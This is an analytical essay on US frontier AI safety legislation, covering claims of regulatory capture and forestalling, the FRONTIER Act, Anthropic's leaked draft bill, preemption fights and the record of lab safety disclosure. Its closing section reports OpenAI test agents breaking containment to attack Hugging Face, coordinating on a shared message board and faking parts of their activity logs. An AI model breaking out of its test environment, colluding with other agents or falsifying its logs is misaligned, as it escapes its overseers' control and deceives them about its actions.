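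Amodei gave another reason in his October 2025 reply to Sacks (covered in Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is persuasive for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't apply to those that train competing models.

Defenders can also point out that leading labs bear the burden first, because they are the ones testers would examine and officials could stop. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. A company that asks for a stronger law after an experience like that is risking its own revenue. But the government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, and a small company might not have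 had the contacts to achieve that.

A company can accept a loss at first and still profit later, as the pricing example shows. Anthropic's claim that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment is similarly uncertain. One critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The critic offered no evidence, and outsiders have little way of checking Anthropic's account either.

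Kahn argues that licensing doesn't have to lead to capture, since many industries thrive under safety regulation. American aviation supports him up to a point. Congress stripped the Civil Aeronautics Board of its control over routes and fares in 1978 and later closed it, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to enforce safety standards, and new airlines entered the market under them. The board had kept competitors out by using its power to decide whether the market needed them, a power that safety regulation doesn't require. But safety regulators can be captured too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

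A rule can also benefit both its sponsor and the public. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling the replacements. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The chemicals needed limits whatever DuPont stood to gain, though its commercial interest was a good reason to check the details of the agreement.

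The pricing example leaves out this kind of benefit. Suppose customers buy 150 million units after the rule and so pay $300 million a year more than they would have at the old price. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, it prevents $1 billion a year in expected damage, and the public is better off even though the market leader is richer. If the rule prevented no disasters, it would mostly transfer money from customers to the leader. Critics and supporters therefore need evidence about safety as well as profits, because we can't infer from the leader's extra margin whether the disaster has become less likely.

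Many of the critics, including Sacks and the open-weight developers, have money at stake, and so do some of Anthropic's defenders. Reid Hoffman, who publicly backed the company against Sacks in 2025, was an early funder of OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board. A financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Sacks is wrong about the 10^25 threshold or that Anthropic is wrong about biological weapons.

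## The case that labs back weak rules to head off stronger ones

While Sacks and his allies worry that safety rules will burden small companies too much, many safety advocates worry that the leading labs will have to do too little. A lab that expects regulation sooner or later may prefer a mild law now to a strict one in two years, and it can improve its chances of getting the mild one by asking for it. Supporting a mild rule, or acting voluntarily, to make a stricter rule less likely is called **forestalling**.

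Critics had little more than suspicion until October 16, 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Hashim (2026) warned in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could end up "forestalling stronger regulation in future".

### How a mild rule can forestall a strict one

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about pollution. In their model, an industry first decides how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and fight for a law, which takes time and money. If the industry has already done enough, the further improvement from a law isn't worth the fight, so the citizens don't organise. The paper also offers some evidence that firms behave this way. American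 companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership of conservation groups grew, and the economists used that membership as a measure of the threat of regulation.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example for AI, that a strict law is worth 10 to the public and would cost the labs 8. A campaign for it costs the public 4 and always succeeds. With no law in place, the public gains 6 by campaigning, so it campaigns. But if the labs first help to pass a mild law that is worth 7 to the public and costs the labs 3, the strict law would add only 3 for the public. That is less than the cost of a campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The labs pay 3 instead of 8, and the public gains 7 instead of 6. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which heading off a stricter law benefits everyone in this way, so a lab's wish to do so doesn't by itself make the mild law bad.

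To a lab, a disclosure law looks like an ideal mild law. The leading labs already publish safety frameworks and system cards, so a duty to publish them would require little new of them, and legislators can tell voters that they have regulated AI. But the citizens in the model know what a law is worth. If a disclosure law mostly codifies what labs already do, it might be worth 1 or 2 rather than 7, and a strict law would still add a lot. Disclosure could then forestall the strict law only if legislators overestimated the value of disclosure or moved on to other issues.

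Within a year of SB 53, Illinois enacted a law requiring yearly audits. If the labs backed SB 53 to stop other states from going further, the plan failed, and Anthropic and OpenAI then supported the stronger Illinois bill.

### Why preemption matters

In the example, the labs' protection is temporary. If a run of accidents raised the value of the strict law from 10 to 12, it would be worth 5 more than the mild law, and a campaign that costs 4 would be worthwhile again. A federal ceiling makes the protection last longer because states can no longer pass stricter laws. Campaigners then have to win in Congress, which might cost them 9.

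| Law already in place | What the strict law would add | Is a campaign in the states worth 4? | Is a campaign in Congress worth 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Mild law worth 7 | 3 | No | No |
| Mild law worth 7, after accidents | 5 | Yes | No |
| Very mild law worth 2 | 8 | Yes | No |

A ceiling would also let the labs offer much less. A law worth only 2 would be enough to dissuade the campaigners from campaigning, and the public would get 2 instead of the 6 it could have had by campaigning in the states. The terms of preemption can therefore matter more than the strength of the accompanying disclosure duty.

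A lab might accept a federal disclosure duty in exchange for relief from state laws, and that relief is valuable even to a company that doesn't want to weaken safety rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he attributed to faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

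In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If Butler is right, the industry needs Congress to do it, and members of Congress can ask for something in return.

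Some of them want preemption for their own reasons. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the bargain fairly openly in a statement that thezvi reproduces, writing that some members have "deep reservations" about passing a bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or federal level.

Anthropic had earlier opposed preemption that came with nothing in exchange. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The lobbying angered White House officials. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the bill. A lab that only wanted the lightest regulation would have supported the moratorium. Still, Anthropic's position was compatible with a later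 trade, since the company said when it endorsed SB 53 that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level" (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's July 2026 proposal, in which states copy one another's laws until Congress can adopt the result, is easy to read as an attempt to head off stronger rules. Once California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, the labs can present them as a consensus, and Congress can make that consensus the upper limit on regulation. Lehane's warning against "policy creep" fits this reading. So does his praise for the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have restricted state laws for three years.

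Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft took the existing floor on state legislation "and turns it into a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose preemption.

But under reverse federalism, Congress could adopt the common state standard as a floor rather than a ceiling. That would raise the requirements in the 47 states that have no frontier law and leave the other three free to add more. OpenAI's later support for four more California bills also suggests it wasn't trying to freeze state law.

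OpenAI's federal proposal was vague about the parts that might constrain labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyzes the proposal, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. It adds that most of what the system needs to work doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers rather than OpenAI would have to build much of it. Such a law could satisfy a demand for regulation years before it restrained anyone.

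### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned part of their June draft into a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and dates the bill's introduction to July 23, 2026. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of rules across fifty states.

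The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, but most of its duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A start-up that spent $1 billion and had just over $50 million in revenue could therefore be large under this bill, though SB 53 would exempt it from most duties. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which addresses part of Sacks's complaint about falling thresholds, at least until Congress amends the law.

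Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The state laws let a lab choose lax thresholds, which these minimums could prevent. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day counts separately, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

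The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California law counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as such an incident only if someone is hurt or killed, and the Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the loss-of-control clause as covering any model that breaks out of the isolated computer system where its developer is testing it. The writer isn't a lawyer, but the plain wording supports this interpretation.

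Besides a yearly auditor, very large developers would each have to retain an "independent verification organisation", which needs a federal licence and must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, while the auditor would only judge whether the developer had followed its own plan. The verification organisation would report to the government at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

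The standard it would apply is weaker than it sounds, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lab that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify a fairly large risk. Whether that argument succeeded would depend largely on the Under Secretary's rules.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could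 then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing duties would survive. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI, and apply their general laws.

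### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft Politico had obtained. A spokesperson said the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill has much the same structure as the FRONTIER Act, but the two differ on who would check the labs and who could stop them.

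| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | In the June framework the draft is based on: 10^25 operations |
| Size test | Revenue and AI spending over three years, in two tiers | In the same framework: over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Public documents | Safety framework that meets federal minimums; report on each model | Safety framework; report on each model |
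| Incidents | Report within 72 hours; no injury needed for stolen weights or loss of control | Report to Commerce; includes models that break containment and enter outside systems |
| Outside evaluators | Federal licence required | Register with Commerce; certify themselves |
| Whistleblowers | No provision in the official summary | Protected |
| Power to block a model | Commerce acts first; a hearing and court review follow | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
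| Federal rulemaking | Extensive | Almost none |
| State law | Displaced on transparency, audits and incidents | The same, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's June framework has a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the framework's revenue and spending tests, and Anthropic has said the draft represents the framework's proposals. If the draft keeps those numbers, it would cover a developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would not apply to that developer, because they cover only developers with some revenue.

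*Disclosure.* Both bills would require the documents that the leading labs already publish. The disclosure duties in Anthropic's draft would put little burden on those labs, as the theory of forestalling predicts, and so would much of the FRONTIER Act's transparency section if the Under Secretary set low minimums. But Anthropic's draft would give Commerce almost no power to raise the requirements later.

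Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The payment rule would stop a lab from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, and evaluators know this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act also lets a lab choose its evaluator, but only from those the government has licensed, and the threat of losing a licence gives evaluators a reason to be strict.

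If an evaluator concluded that a model already on sale could help a terrorist release a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend the model that day and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would instead have to take its case to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He adds that Commerce would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

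Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both stop other federal agencies from acting separately. The draft bars any other department or officer from suspending a model, while the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only one available on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Objections to this restriction in Anthropic's draft therefore apply to the FRONTIER Act as well.

Anthropic's draft bill would preempt state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, but it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It goes further than the Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. This could matter soon, because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of its advanced models until it has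 adequate safeguards, and a clause like Anthropic's might prevent a state court from granting one.

Some parts of the draft are stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Bullock liked its rules on auditors' access to information, though he thought they needed more work and had constitutional problems. He also praised the draft for using auditors on a continuing basis, but the FRONTIER Act already calls for "ongoing assessment" of the largest developers.

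### Objections and Anthropic's reply

Hashim's main complaint was that the bill couldn't keep up with the technology. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the states would lose their power to do so, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He thought this was indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. In the earlier example's terms, the draft would have made a campaign for the strict law more expensive just as that law was becoming more valuable.

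Calvin wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry" and that passing it would leave people less protected from catastrophes than existing law does. Whether he is right depends on what courts would do today, and nobody has tested whether a state court would halt a frontier model over a risk that hasn't materialised. The bill might remove a power that turns out to be of little use, or it might remove the only power a state has when the federal government refuses to act.

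*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, accused Anthropic of trying to use a Republican Congress's last weeks to preempt important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared government action against itself more than it feared a government too weak to restrain everyone. He said he hadn't had time to read the bill and relied on people who had. He also inferred the timing, since Anthropic never publicly asked Congress to pass the draft before January.

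The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own standard. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law, so by Anthropic's reasoning it shouldn't have preempted any state laws.

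Bullock was more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs by proposing one, according to CNA. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, at a time when political support for safety laws had grown. He suggested a motive other than heading off stronger rules: someone who took safety seriously might want to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers because they are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes.

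Anthropic had grounds for this fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June export controls forced it to withdraw two models, from June 12 to July 1 according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Distrust of the president explains why the draft requires Commerce to go before a judge and gives it so little power to write rules. It might also explain the lack of licensing, since a hostile administration could license only the evaluators it liked. But it doesn't explain the limits on state courts and legislatures, which don't answer to the president. Those limits are the best evidence in the draft for the charge that Anthropic backs weak rules to head off stronger ones, although a company that feared an arbitrary president might also fear fifty state attorneys general.

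Cimino replied to the critics a few days after the leak. He said the draft put the June framework into bill form for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it that way. It didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, he said, and some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to be law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and he promised to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

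Cimino was less willing to compromise on the power to block a model. He wanted courts to move quickly in an emergency, as they can for dangerous workplaces, but thought this power needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever did. He also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with reports that it barred every other agency from suspending a model, so the next version would need to clarify this.

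Mowshowitz answered that AI disasters, unlike most workplace accidents, may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. He pointed out that even the workplace safety law Cimino had cited lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. The government's only source of information inside the lab would probably be the independent evaluator, which the lab would have picked. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

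They also disagreed about whether the draft reflected lessons from the summer's incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz said such an incident wouldn't trigger anything under the draft because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Cimino said Anthropic had added a duty to report models that break containment and gain access to outside systems, which seems to cover the Hugging Face attack. If the duty works as he described, such an attack would have to be reported, and Mowshowitz was right only that it wouldn't trigger the draft's provisions on blocking. The casualty and damage thresholds come from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses them too.

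Mowshowitz did welcome the power to halt a lab's internal use of a model, calling it a big improvement on earlier rules. The FRONTIER Act already included that power in July.

### Trahan's November outline

The midterm elections in November weakened the industry's bargaining position. Democrats, who have been more hostile to preemption, won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that includes "floor preemption". The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave stronger ones in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

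A federal floor removes most of what a lab could gain by forestalling stronger rules. In the earlier example, campaigners could return to the states after an accident at a cost of 4, and a federal law worth only 2 wouldn't deter them. The labs would still benefit from uniform rules across the states that accepted the federal standard.

It could be difficult to decide which state laws are "more protective". California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than 72 hours. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is higher than the FRONTIER Act's $1 million, but the federal fine grows every day. If courts compared whole statutes, New York's law might be preempted because of its weaker parts. If they compared provisions one at a time, developers could end up with the patchwork of federal and state duties they wanted to escape.

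Trahan hadn't published the full text of the revision by November 29. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have responded publicly to the outline, although Amodei came close to its position on November 30, when he wrote that federal law should be primarily a floor. If Anthropic's next draft follows his essay, it will drop most of what made the October version look like an attempt to head off stronger rules.

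The trade could still happen, however. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even if all Democrats agree, they will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own catastrophic-risk bill. Republicans could ask for a ceiling in return for their votes, and the labs would then have to say whether they wanted one.

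## Whether competition eroded voluntary disclosure, and whether law has reversed it

The race argument for SB 53 assumes that competition reduces voluntary safety disclosure. Anthropic predicted this when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. By then, three leading developers had released major models with late or missing safety reports, and OpenAI had written into its safety plan that it might scale back its commitments. It is harder to show that competition caused these events than that they happened.

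### Late and missing system cards

The labs had twice promised to disclose more, with no penalty for breaking either promise. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them.

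Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025. It published the system card (Google calls them model cards) 22 days later, and the six-page document contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model was ready for general use. But calling the release experimental did not make the model safer, and paying subscribers could use it from the first day.

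OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. Two days later, OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a full system card, which lends that explanation some support, but OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published its system card on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly in the meantime. They worked for its competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

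Competition is a plausible reason for all of this, though the best evidence concerns testing rather than documents. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut safety testers' time from months to days because it was under pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

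But Anthropic faced the same competitors that spring, and it published a system card of more than 100 pages the day it released Claude Opus 4. Pressure on every lab can't by itself explain why only some published on time. xAI had not published a comparable safety report for Grok 3, so its Grok 4 card, though late, was not a decline from an earlier standard.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the clearest admission that competition reduces disclosure. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. But it published a long system card on the model's risks at the same time. Competition seems to have kept OpenAI from publishing what would help a rival build a similar model, but to have affected what it published about risk much less.

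SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report no later than it releases the model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were above the law's computing threshold, the same delays would now be illegal. GPT-4.1 is harder to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

### Two weakened commitments

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the plan that sets out which safeguards its models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

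This clause depends on competition, because only another developer's release can trigger it. But OpenAI could defend it without mentioning market share, since strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get dangerous help from a rival's. However, several labs could reason this way in turn, each relaxing its safeguards a little because another had. The clause also doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least learn that it had made one.

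Anthropic retreated further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors moved ahead quickly.

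This is the strongest evidence for the race argument, because Anthropic cut a safety commitment and named its competitors as a reason. But it also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which makes a pledge tied to thresholds hard to apply, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic evidently thought better tests would have helped, but they wouldn't have if competition had been the only problem.

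The new policy also called for regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, so Anthropic was promising more disclosure even as it reduced its commitments to act. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and was not meant to prevent such a change. When Anthropic published its plan for complying with the law, it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance plan, the law would have let Anthropic remove it openly.

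### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases can mislead, because critics notice a missing system card but rarely mention one published on time. The broadest systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes.) Each edition scores companies by how many of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing the computing power used for training or evaluating risks before release.

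| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, as a reversal of earlier progress. However, the two averages do not measure the same thing, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became less transparent.

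*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the original indicators, so its scores are more comparable to those of 2023, but the researchers changed how they collected information. They asked companies to submit reports, and each company revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from asking companies for information. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of disclosure rules, because it suggests that companies withhold some information only because nobody has requested it.

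In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14, and Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged about 30. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly 8 of the 17 points by which the average fell.

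Comparing individual companies avoids the newcomer problem. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Anthropic and Mistral were among the six companies that did not submit reports, which may explain part of their losses. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and still lost many points. They may have disclosed less, or the new indicators may have been harder to satisfy.

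A company dropping a figure it used to publish is better evidence of declining disclosure than any change in scores. Wan and colleagues found some cases. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers.

The index also covers much more than safety. In 2025, 34 of the indicators concerned data, computing power and other inputs, where companies disclosed least. Copyright lawsuits, which have nothing to do with a race to cut safety testing, give developers a strong reason to hide their training data. Companies did somewhat better on risk. They generally published their risk evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

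Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, not pressure across the industry. Their main evidence is the spread, from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. This counts against a simple account in which competition makes every company less open. But IBM sells to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so it loses less by being open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these five want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in an excellent one. One would expect this if disclosure informs rivals and customers don't pay for it.

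Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. A colleague reviewed his contributions. The latest available edition, from December 2025, came out before SB 53 took effect, so the index can't show whether the law improved disclosure.

### Safety frameworks after January 2026

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered how Anthropic would evaluate cyber, biological and nuclear risks and the risk of losing control of a model, as well as its safeguards and incident response. Little of this was new for Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published frameworks before the law required them. The main change for these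 companies in January was that they could be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

Seven months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She wasn't accusing anyone of breaking the law. California has no yearly audit to check compliance.

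#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework requires safeguards against an AI that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken the framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

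OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card released with the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model led public tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgment.

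Whichever reading is right, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. It could easily have avoided the dispute by publishing a revised framework and its reasons before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

Still, the Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. Before 2026, the alleged conduct would at worst have been a broken promise. The Attorney General can now investigate it under SB 53, although his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California is not known to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under the law.

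### How the July 2026 incidents came to light

California's incident reporting faced its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days.

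SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs, but the law's deception clause requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

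A broader definition would have made only a limited difference, because California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and its announcement came well within 15 days of that. A company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so monitoring matters as much as reporting.

OpenAI later volunteered much more detail about the agents' conduct than about its own. At a security conference in August, its staff revealed that the agents had worked together through message boards, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The company also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed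 not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

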